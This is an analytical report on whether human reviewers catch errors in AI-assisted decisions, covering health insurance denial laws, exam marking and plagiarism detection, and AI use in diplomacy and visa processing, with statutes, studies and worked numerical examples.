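In 2021, insurers denied more than 49 million claims and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to California state senator Josh Becker. That is fewer than about 98,000 appeals. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) quotes Becker, who cited the Kaiser Family Foundation for the figures.

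People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate on appeal higher than the error rate among all denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill, or too confused by the denial letter, to appeal. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer made a mistake. If the doctor's office forgot to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, both the denial and the reversal may have been right on the evidence available at the time.

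A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. Independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed, to estimate the error rate. To calculate how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes, they would also need the cases where a reviewer overrode a proposed denial. Counts of denials don't include those cases because the patients got their treatment.

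### What the statutes require

California's *SB 1120* (2024) prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make these decisions, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The California Assembly's analysis of *SB 1120* shows that the rule about licensed reviewers predates the AI law. SB 1120 added that the software must use the patient's own clinical information, may not rely solely on group data and must be open to state inspection.

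California also requires an insurer that denies a request to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a reviewer who signs a batch of denials can expect calls about them. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, only maximums of five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which has applied since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial", exercise independent medical judgement and not rely "solely" on anyone else's recommendation. It doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a recommendation from a nurse or an outside contractor. It also doesn't list what the director must read, so a director who glances at one laboratory result and then accepts the software's proposal could argue that she did not rely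 "solely" on the software.

An earlier House version of the Arizona bill had two provisions that were later dropped. One would have banned the use of AI to deny claims. The other would have made it unprofessional conduct for a health professional to deny a claim without individual review, which would have given reviewers a personal reason to refuse impossible workloads.

Texas's Senate Bill 815 of 2025 instead restricts the software. It bars automated systems from making a denial, even in part, and lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of such systems at any time. But if software recommends a denial and a doctor approves it in seconds, the insurer can say that the doctor made the decision.

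Federal regulations require a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise to review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The plan must consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. CMS guidance from February 2024 allows algorithms to assist, but a plan may not end a patient's nursing care based only on a predicted length of stay.

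| Rule | Licensed reviewer | Individual review of the record | Independent judgement | Minimum time | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Yes | Yes | Implied: software may not supplant a provider's decision | No | State can inspect the software |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director | Individual review, but no list of what to read | Yes | No | No |
| Texas SB 815 | Not in this law | Not in this law | Implied: software may not make any part of a denial | No | State can inspect use of the software |
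| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes | Yes | Not explicit | No | General audits of plans |
| WISeR terms | Yes | Medical review of every refusal | Not explicit | No | CMS audits decisions |

None of these rules would require the insurer whose five doctors review 3,000 files a day to hire more doctors. A court or regulator could still decide that 48 seconds is too short to review a patient's history, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did not accept Uber's two-person rule as proof of meaningful human review.

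An inspector may also find that a program uses the right clinical information without learning whether the doctors who approve its recommendations read anything. To learn that, the inspector would have to reopen a sample of denied files and check the decisions. Of the five rules, the WISeR terms come closest to requiring this.

### Enforcement and the WISeR results

California can fine a health plan for each failure to comply with the law. *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the California Department of Insurance's explanation of the law for insurers, mostly restates the law's duties and does not specify how thoroughly a reviewer must read a file.

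The enforcement record is more detailed for WISeR. In the first three months, CMS demanded information or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the problems were late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a corrective plan for missing its deadlines, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot. These demands push the companies to work faster. Regulators have to redo a review to tell whether it was careless, which is harder than checking a log for missed deadlines.

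WISeR also pays the companies a share of the savings from care they refuse. According to EFF records reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary warned that this gave them "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several countermeasures. A company earns nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, loses money if audits find its decisions inaccurate, and bears the cost of every resubmission. The rules on overturned refusals and resubmissions work only if the doctor persists. If she gives up after one mistaken refusal, the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the mistake.

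Officials estimated that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first try, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Cohere Health, the company handling requests there, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. That claim is consistent with the estimate, because a person signs each refusal. The estimate does not show how often those people disagreed with the software. In June 2026, the office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter asking CMS for the number of approvals, refusals and appeals in each state. Those figures would help, but they would not show how often reviewers overrode the software either.

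The best evidence on results so far is a research letter in the medical journal JAMA by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country. In the program's first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

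Patients can also miss treatments that no reviewer refused. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoman, used to drive two and a half hours to a clinic every quarter for an injection in his spine. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that he needed two trips for one injection this year, because on the first he learned that he needed approval. The clinic then asked him to come in a third time to fill out a form, and he hasn't gone. If he stops having the injections, the missed ones will still count towards the fall in services.

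## Do teachers and examiners catch errors in machine grading?

Like insurers, school systems and exam boards have too much to review easily, with millions of answers to mark. They also have no test that can confirm a mark the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. The right mark for an essay is usually the one that trained examiners would agree on, and they don't always agree. So to measure how often reviewers catch a wrong mark, researchers have to use work whose mark nobody would dispute, or treat a second examiner's mark as correct.

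### What exam authorities ask for

In England, AI may not mark students' work alone. Ofqual, which regulates about 240 exam boards and other awarding organisations, told all of them in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that those rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* adds that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", so software cannot be one.

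Ofqual also worries that AI marks could be biased or wrong, and that nobody could explain them. Students in England can challenge a mark and have it reviewed. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) argues that this right is harder to uphold if the explanation for a mark is unreliable or missing. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). The ban therefore aims to keep marks open to challenge as well as to prevent errors.

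Exam boards can still use AI to check their examiners. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Bauckham told MPs AI could detect unexpected patterns in an examiner's marking. The examiner marks first and the software then looks for problems, the same order as in Penda Health's clinics.

Ofqual's rule is stricter than the EU AI Act, which does not require a person to decide every mark when a marking system is on its high-risk list. But Ofqual's rule depends on the word "sole", much as Article 22 of the GDPR depends on "solely". The 2024 paper doesn't specify how much of the judging a person must do, or for how long. An examiner who approves an AI's mark after five seconds has arguably not exercised any judgement, but an exam board could claim that the AI was not the sole marker. Ofqual updated the paper in July 2026 without changing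 its regulatory approach, according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

The e-Assessment Association, a body for the digital assessment industry, objects that human examiners also get tired and drift from the standard. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated human marks on more than 91% of answers, and low-confidence answers went to people. The marks disagreed on up to 9% of answers, and we can't tell from the figure how many of those the reviewers saw. The objection is still fair, because AI marking should be compared with real examiners rather than perfect ones. Ofqual replies that the evidence has to be specific to the context, since marking a maths exam differs greatly from marking an English one.

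Texas is much more permissive. A computer scores the written answers on its state tests, and most of those scores stand without anyone reading the answers.

### A proposed mark of five out of ten

The most direct evidence on whether teachers correct a wrong mark comes from Greece. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 working teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark and asked what mark the work deserved.

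The five-part exercise came from the teacher's own subject, and a list showed which parts were right or wrong. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed it to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five parts were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The proposed 5 was three points too low in the first case and three points too high in the second, which the teacher could see just by counting the right answers.

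The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the harsh 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, while one who raises it to 7 or overshoots to 9 has a gap of 1.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, mark from a "colleague" | Average gap, mark from "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
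| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from AI. The AI label made the remaining gap 22% larger, or 0.30 points, after adjusting for teachers' age, education, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

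A school that replaced the AI with a second teacher would still have had most of this error. Even when teachers thought a colleague had set the harsh mark, they ended up 1.38 points from a fair mark that they could work out from the list.

These averages don't show how often teachers caught the errors. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher corrected half the error, or that half of them corrected all of it and the rest left the mark alone. Every teacher also saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show what they would have given without one. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a follow-up trial that includes grading without AI as a comparison.

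For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference. The adjusted estimate was −0.11 points, meaning slightly better correction of the AI's marks, but the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is possible in either direction. The best evidence that the label's effect depends on whether the marks are harsh or lenient comes from an analysis of both versions together, which found a significant difference between the two effects.

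The lenient marks also left larger gaps from the fair mark than the harsh ones did, regardless of who had supposedly set them. Silicon Canals, a technology site that examined the paper, suggests that teachers tend to raise marks, which would move a harsh 5 towards the fair mark of 8 but keep a lenient 5 away from the fair mark of 2.

### Does a strict machine seem more competent?

After giving their mark, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to try to explain the label's effect. For harsh marks, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two ratings overlap.

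The researchers think teachers take strictness as a sign that the AI is competent and accountable, so they leave its harsh marks in place. They trust a lenient AI less and correct it more readily. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

This explanation is less secure than the main result. The teachers rated the grader after giving their mark, so someone who left the 5 unchanged had a reason to describe the grader as capable. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. If they thought less of the AI, it is hard to see how a high opinion of its competence could have made them defer to it more.

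The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Monash Business School warns from this that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. That goes further than the data, because some of the confidence intervals overlap and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

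On average, the teachers were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5) and somewhat disagreed that doing so was ethical (−1.33). Several pointed out that an AI system would have no information about whether a student had missed lessons through illness or came from an abusive home. These doubts evidently did not make them check this mark more carefully.

The experiment gave teachers a list that made the correct answer easy to find, so that it could isolate the effect of the label. Teachers have no such list in ordinary marking, and they may be tired or short of time. Goulas and colleagues note that these conditions could make teachers rely more on the AI or trust their own judgement more. The participants marked one exercise for a fictional student, in a survey that took a median of 7.2 minutes. Their average age was 49, compared with 40 for the profession, according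 to Silicon Canals. About 8% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Greek school teachers.

### Marking essays without an answer list

The errors of real grading systems may be harder to see. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that researchers led by the university had three leading AI systems grade more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems gave the same degree classification as the human examiners only around half the time. They often misjudged the best and worst essays, and the researchers warn that relying on AI grades "underestimates brilliance".

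An AI that gives a brilliant essay an ordinary mark is grading too harshly, and the Greek teachers corrected harsh errors less when they came from AI. The teacher would also have to recognise the essay's brilliance without an answer key. However, the Cambridge comparison treats the human grade as correct, so some of the mismatches may be cases where two human examiners would also have disagreed.

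Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, tested two widely used grading tools and found that grades varied considerably for identical work. The tools also tended to reward students who copied the suggested improvements word for word over those who made equivalent changes in their own words. A teacher who sees only one mark for each essay would have no sign of either fault, though she might notice the first if she ran the same essay twice.

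### What an acceptance rate can show

Schools can easily count how often teachers accept a machine's suggested mark. BusyBee, a grading assistant for American schools, proposes a score and a comment for each piece of work, and no grade reaches a student until a teacher approves it. Its maker, Agilix Labs (2026), reports from three million submissions that teachers approved 48% of the suggestions without edits at launch and 63% a year later. The company presents the rise as evidence of growing trust.

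The acceptance rate depends on three things that the company didn't report. If e is again the model's error rate, c the share of wrong suggestions that teachers edit and n the share of right ones that they edit anyway, the share they approve unedited is:

(1 − e)(1 − n) + e(1 − c)

An increase could mean that the model got better, that teachers made fewer needless edits, or that they stopped catching its errors. The table gives an invented example of each, starting from a model that gets 60 out of 100 suggestions right.

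| Per 100 suggestions | Right | Right and approved unedited | Wrong and approved unedited | Total approved unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60 | 42 | 6 | 48 |
| A year later, if the model improved | 87 | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| A year later, if teachers made fewer needless edits | 60 | 57 | 6 | 63 |
| A year later, if teachers checked less | 60 | 45 | 18 | 63 |

The acceptance rate is 63% in all three cases, but the number of wrong suggestions that reach students differs. It falls to 2 in the first case, where trust would be justified, stays at 6 in the second, and triples to 18 in the third, where trust would be dangerous.

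There are other possible explanations. Teachers who disliked the tool may have stopped using it, which would raise the acceptance rate among those who remained. Some edits may have changed only the wording of a comment, not the score. Busy teachers may also approve suggestions without reading the work. In a survey that Agilix cites as a reason to use the tool, American teachers reported working an average of 49 hours a week, ten more than their contracts require. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to re-mark a random sample of the approved submissions without seeing the AI's score.

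### How Texas scores written answers

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. The engine learns to imitate the scores people gave to earlier answers. State officials say it differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not keep learning from one answer to the next.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a "hybrid scoring model". An automated engine first scores every answer to the English-language tests. At least 25% of the answers in each subject and grade then go to trained scorers, partly so that the agency can monitor the engine. People also score answers that the engine marks as unusual, such as those that are very short, mostly copied from the test passage or full of words absent from its training answers. They also score answers where the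 engine has low confidence that its score matches the one a person would give, which often lie on the border between two scores. Whenever a person scores an answer, the person's score counts. People score all the answers to the Spanish-language tests.

A human is therefore in the loop for about a quarter of the English-language answers. For the rest, staff monitor the human and machine scores every day, which is closer to a human on the loop. As in other systems that route by confidence, an error scored with high confidence has little chance of reaching a person.

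Unlike the Greek teachers, who decide whether to accept a proposed score, the scorers score the answer again. This should protect them from automation bias if they don't see the engine's score first, but the agency's document does not specify whether they see it.

Before using the engine on a question, the agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The engine met this standard on answers from spring 2023, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024) by Education Service Center Region 13, a regional body that supports Texas schools. If two people give the same score to 70% of essays, an engine that matches a human scorer on 70% passes, even though it differs on the other 30%. The test is reasonable for deciding whether the engine can replace a second scorer, but it does not establish that the engine's score or the human's is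 right. An engine could also pass on average and still do badly on an unusual kind of essay.

The first tests scored this way had a spike in zeros on the writing questions. Texas Education Agency officials gave other reasons for the low scores, including that many of the students were retaking the exam. In a letter to schools, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), the agency said districts could make appointments to view the answers that had scored zero but could not request a rescore during these appointments.

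The main argument for the engine is cost. The agency says that having people score every essay would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

### What the Texas rescores show

A district that disagrees with a score can ask for a person to score the answer again. It pays $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. KSAT, a San Antonio broadcaster, carried the figures for the reading tests:

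| Spring tests | Rescoring requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after these reviews. The engine had given 58% of the original scores and people the other 42%. Changes affected less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests.

The engine's share of the scores later raised, 58%, has to be compared with its share of all scores. If the engine's score was used for 75% of all answers and a person's for 25%, an answer scored by a person was about 2.2 times as likely to have its score raised later, so on these numbers alone people look less reliable than the engine.

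But that comparison is unfair to the human scorers, because they get the unusual and borderline answers. A second reader is more likely to disagree about an essay that falls between a 2 and a 3 than about one that clearly deserves a 2, so the human scorers could be more accurate than the engine and still have a larger share of their scores changed.

Districts request rescoring for the tests where a higher score would be most useful, so the requests are not a random sample either. Texas grades its schools from A to F according to how many students reach certain levels, and the state can take control of a school after several years of poor results. In 2026 the agency automatically rescored, for free, the longer answers of students who were one point short of the next level. An official from one district said it therefore requested rescoring for students who were two points short.

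Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% came back with a higher score. If the rest were unchanged, the district owed about $168,000 in fees. It estimates that its requests and the automatic rescores together helped five schools get a better rating, including one that moved from a D to a C. The North East district looked at several students' scores and submitted none because it decided that rescoring would not help the students or its schools. Some of its students' scores may still have been wrong.

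Some scores would go up even if the original scorer had done nothing wrong. Suppose two competent people give different scores to 30% of essays, and the second score is higher in half of those cases. Rescoring would then raise 15% of a random selection of essays. In Texas, the 13,300 raised scores equal about 21% of the number of requests, although some may have come from the automatic rescores rather than from requests. Without knowing how often two people disagree on the same kinds of answers, we can't tell how much of that 21% is due to mistakes.

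As with insurance appeals, the figure of less than 0.5% leaves out any mistakes in the answers that nobody rescored, so it is not an error rate for the original scores.

The rise in rescoring requests may have causes other than a worse scoring engine. Allison Matney, who directs a Texas centre on school accountability, attributes it to superintendents learning about the process from one another and from the press. Some districts also said the free automatic rescores left them with money to submit more tests. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin sees a lack of trust in the scores, whether a person or a machine gave them.

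To compare the engine with human scorers, the agency would need to have both score a random sample of ordinary answers, then ask experienced examiners to judge the disagreements without knowing which score came from the engine.

### When software accuses a student

Schools also use software that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of work, and these estimates can be harder to check than marks. A teacher who doubts a proposed mark can compare the essay with the marking scheme, but she may not be able to tell who wrote an essay by rereading it. If she has no other information, her agreement with the detector adds no evidence.

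In England, a student who passes off AI work as their own can in extreme cases lose an entire A-level or other qualification, according to LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says*. There were 100 proven cases of plagiarism involving AI in GCSEs and A-levels in summer 2025, up from 85 the year before. These figures count only proven cases, so they don't measure how many students used AI or how many were falsely accused.

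Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises awarding organisations to treat detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants". It also advises them to consider the risk that a tool will flag a student's own writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). The note gives no rate for either error and creates no new legal duties. It also points out that moderators who concentrate on finding AI writing may have less attention for the rest of their work.

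Even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrongful accusations if most students are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a hypothetical detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones. It flags 40 AI-written essays and 19 honest ones, so about a third of the accused students are innocent. If only 10 of the essays are AI-written, it flags 8 of them and about 20 honest ones, so most of the accused are innocent. A teacher who confirms every flag prevents none of these wrongful accusations.

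She can do better with evidence that the detector didn't use. Suppose the school asks all 59 flagged students in the first example to explain their essays. If 90% of the honest students and 30% of the others can, the school drops 17 of the 19 false accusations and keeps 28 of the 40 true ones. It would still punish two innocent students, so it might also want to look at students' drafts or earlier supervised work.

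Bauckham calls teachers' knowledge of their pupils the "most powerful weapon" against AI cheating, because teachers can tell if coursework doesn't match a pupil's earlier work. A mismatch gives the teacher some independent evidence, although the pupil may simply have improved. Chowen (2026) reports in *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* that Bauckham thinks detection tools are losing the advantage they had when students copied text directly. He also said that students had admitted to him that they used AI but asked him not to tell their teachers.

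Changing the coursework itself could give reviewers better evidence. Bauckham has suggested more supervision, or linking coursework to a written or spoken exam that tests whether the student understands it. In a survey of more than 4,500 teachers in England for Ofqual, 70% thought unsupervised written coursework should not count towards final GCSE and A-level grades.

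## What does human control require in diplomacy, and has it been tested?

Foreign ministries have promised to keep people in control of AI, but no published field test appears to have measured how often diplomats catch its mistakes. The evidence consists of official policies, figures on how many staff use the tools, court cases about visas, and experiments in which non-diplomats did other tasks.

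### Three kinds of work

*AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a December 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists uses of AI ranging from drafting speeches and sorting consular emails to detecting early signs of conflict and simulating negotiations. The person in charge has a different job in each case.

| Work | What the person decides | What counts as an error | What the reviewer can check it against |
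|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and summarising | Whether the text is fit to send | A claim the sources don't support, or a missing point the reader needed | The sources |
| Visa decisions | Whether this applicant meets the legal criteria | Refusing someone who qualifies, or admitting someone who doesn't | Documents, records and an interview |
| Advice on negotiations or crises | What the government will offer, accept or threaten | Advice that rests on false facts or overlooks an important option or reaction | Often only other people's judgement |

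The outcome of diplomatic advice does not prove whether the advice was good. A neighbouring government may reject a sensible offer because of its own election, and a reckless threat may happen to work. A reviewer can still check the facts behind the advice and ask which options it leaves out.

### Sixty-two thousand users

The US State Department built a chatbot, StateChat, for work such as research and drafting. It can draw on internal cables, the formal reports that embassies send home. StateChat handles sensitive but not classified information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). In July 2026, the department published a playbook that offers StateChat as a model for other agencies. The playbook reports more than 62,000 users across 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion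 Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026).

The department surveyed users in August and September 2025, and 90% of regular users said StateChat saved them time. They reported saving an average of 1.6 hours per week per task. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, adds that the 2,706 people who gave usable answers had all volunteered. The department considers the results unsuitable for statistical inference, since people who like a tool may be more willing to answer questions about it.

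Some regular users in the survey, at most a tenth, saved no time. They complained of poor answers, and some spent longer verifying the output than the task itself would have taken them. But this group may include some of the people who checked the output most carefully.

Time saved is a poor measure of whether review works. Suppose a briefing takes an hour to write by hand and StateChat drafts it in two minutes. One diplomat skims the draft for eight minutes and saves 50 minutes. Her colleague spends 65 minutes checking every statement against the cables and loses seven minutes. The survey would record a success for the first diplomat and a disappointment for her colleague, even if only the colleague found a serious error.

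Checking everything is not realistic either. State Department staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helped pay for StateChat.

The State Department relies mainly on training. It has trained about 55,000 people to use generative AI, but Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026) observes that employees still need to learn when to question its answers. The Belfer Center wants promotion to depend partly on using AI successfully. If managers measured success by how much diplomats used AI or how much time they saved, they would penalise those who read the cables themselves.

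### Who decides, and who owns the result

The State Department now plans to use agents, AI systems that carry out several steps without a separate request for each. Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, said in April 2026 that employees should understand the outcomes "are owned by them". FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on 'high-volume workflows'* (2026) reports that she also said agents could stress-test policies, but people would still make foreign-policy decisions.

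This settles who answers for a decision, but it is harder to say where a decision begins. Suppose officials ask an agent to test five responses to a border incident. It rates two of them unworkable, the officials drop those two, and the minister chooses among the remaining three. She makes the decision, but the agent has narrowed her options. To review the agent's work, somebody would have to read its case against the two responses the minister never saw.

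The playbook also describes hypothetical agents that would help a diplomat while she drafts a cable. One would flag relevant guidance, another would check related cables and a third would suggest formatting. If the second agent missed an important cable, she might make an error of omission by assuming that no such cable existed.

Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) makes a broader promise. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement*, updated in December 2025, commits it to "always maintaining human oversight ('Human-in-the-Loop')". DFAT names an accountable owner for each use of AI and requires staff to complete training before they get access. But the statement equates oversight with having a human in the loop, and it doesn't specify what the person must read or when they must act. It also excludes rule-based automation, so the promise wouldn't cover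 a fixed rule that holds back every application with a missing date, even though the applicant might wait as long as if AI had held it back.

The State Department was more specific about an earlier project, in which a model helped decide which old cables the public could see. In a presentation, the State Department (2024) reported that the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and that humans would "always be in the loop" to label training data, check quality, review the cables the model was unsure of and notice when topics changed over time.

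Strictly speaking, only the cables that the system classifies with low confidence have a human in the loop. As with the Texas scoring engine, only a quality check can catch a mistake made with high confidence, such as clearing a cable that still identifies a confidential source.

### When "took note of" becomes "welcomed"

Reviewing a diplomatic summary can involve checking individual verbs. Suppose an embassy cable says that a neighbouring government "took note of" a proposal for joint border inspections during talks. A chatbot summarises this cable and 29 others for the foreign minister, and writes that the neighbour "welcomed" the proposal.

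The UN General Assembly has stated that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, whereas "welcomed" signals support. If the minister publicly thanks the neighbour for its support, the neighbour may have to deny it, and a government that was still undecided may now find it harder to agree.

The summary is fluent and plausible, so the reviewer needs the original words to find the mistake. She also needs to know the convention, because someone new to diplomacy could compare the two texts and see only a harmless paraphrase. In the last column there is a second error, because the summary also leaves out the neighbour's objection to the cost.

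| What the reviewer has | Can she catch "welcomed"? | Can she catch the missing objection? |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | Only if she already knows the neighbour's position | Only if she already knows about the objection |
| The summary, with a link from each sentence to its source | Yes, if she opens the link | Not reliably, because no sentence links to it |
| The summary and all 30 cables, with time to read them | Yes | Yes |

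If she spends four minutes on each cable, reading all 30 takes two hours, which may be as long as she would need to write the summary herself. A ministry could reduce the work by having her check only the sentences that describe other governments' positions, but she could still miss the objection.

Telling her to be more suspicious would not be a substitute for letting her read the cables, because with only the summary she might soften the word "welcomed" as readily when it was accurate as when it was wrong.

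### Why nobody knows the catch rate

A ministry may have to wait months to learn which AI outputs were wrong. If an AI system summarises a neighbouring country's view of joint inspections, for example, the ministry may not learn that country's real view until a vote. The country may have changed its mind by then, so the vote would not establish whether the summary was accurate.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking summaries for errors, because they aren't allowed to read the original cables. A ministry could do this internally, but publishing the errors might reveal what its embassies reported or embarrass the governments they reported on.

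Experienced diplomats may also disagree about the right answer. One might include a deputy minister's passing remark in a one-page summary, while another would leave it out. The disagreement is worse for advice because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had made a different offer.

These obstacles are smaller for summaries than for advice. A ministry could take summaries of old public cables, plant errors like "welcomed" in some of them, and ask desk officers to review them. The officers' reviews could be checked against the cables immediately. If the officers caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be roughly 36% to 64%, or wider if a few officers did most of the reviewing. As in the medical experiments, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, but the ministry would still learn more from this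 test than from a survey of time saved.

### The American rules on high-impact AI

The State Department must follow the rules for federal agencies in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It replaced one from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

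The memorandum treats AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules simply by adding a reviewer. An organisation can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way, provided the reviewer's involvement is real.

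Some uses are presumed to be high-impact when they meet the "principal basis" test. These include translation that directly informs an agency's decision and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the United States, so a visa risk score could qualify. The European Commission's draft guidance is more lenient on translation, since it allows neutral translation of an interview to be exempt.

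The list also includes decisions about federal employees' promotion. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025) describes a plan to have StateChat help pick the officers who sit on the department's promotion panels. The department could argue that choosing panel members is different from evaluating candidates, although the choice of members may affect who gets promoted.

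For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before deployment and assess its likely effects. Someone who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must monitor the system, train the people who use it and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

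The memorandum does not define suitable oversight. It requires training and "assessment" for the people who operate the AI. An agency could reasonably read this as a reason to measure how many errors they catch, but the memorandum does not require it to. Like the EU AI Act, the memorandum sets no minimum for the share of errors operators must catch or the time they must spend on each case.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice that would seriously impede critical operations, and small pilots are exempt. An official can also exempt a listed use by explaining in writing why it is not high-impact, though the agency must generally publish a summary of that explanation and of any waiver. The memorandum does not cover purely rule-based systems or AI used as a component of a national security system, a category that can include systems holding information classified for foreign-policy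 reasons. It also creates no rights for the public, so a visa applicant can't sue over a consulate's failure to follow it.

Negotiation advice is not on the list. Advice in a military crisis could still meet the general definition because it affects people's safety, but the systems that provide it may well be exempt as national security systems.

### What a visa officer sees

An American visa is still formally a human decision. Mondaq's *The New Reality Of Consular Visa Processing*, a legal commentary from July 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI system approves or refuses visas by itself. Software may instead work "upstream" by comparing, flagging or summarising information before the officer opens the file. (The EU AI Act lists comparable visa tools as high-risk.)

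Suppose a tool reports that an applicant's job dates differ from those on her online professional profile. The officer can check whether the dates really differ, whether the profile belongs to her and whether the difference matters. If the tool has found another woman with the same name, the officer might notice the error by following a link to the profile, but could not detect it from a note that reads "employment dates inconsistent".

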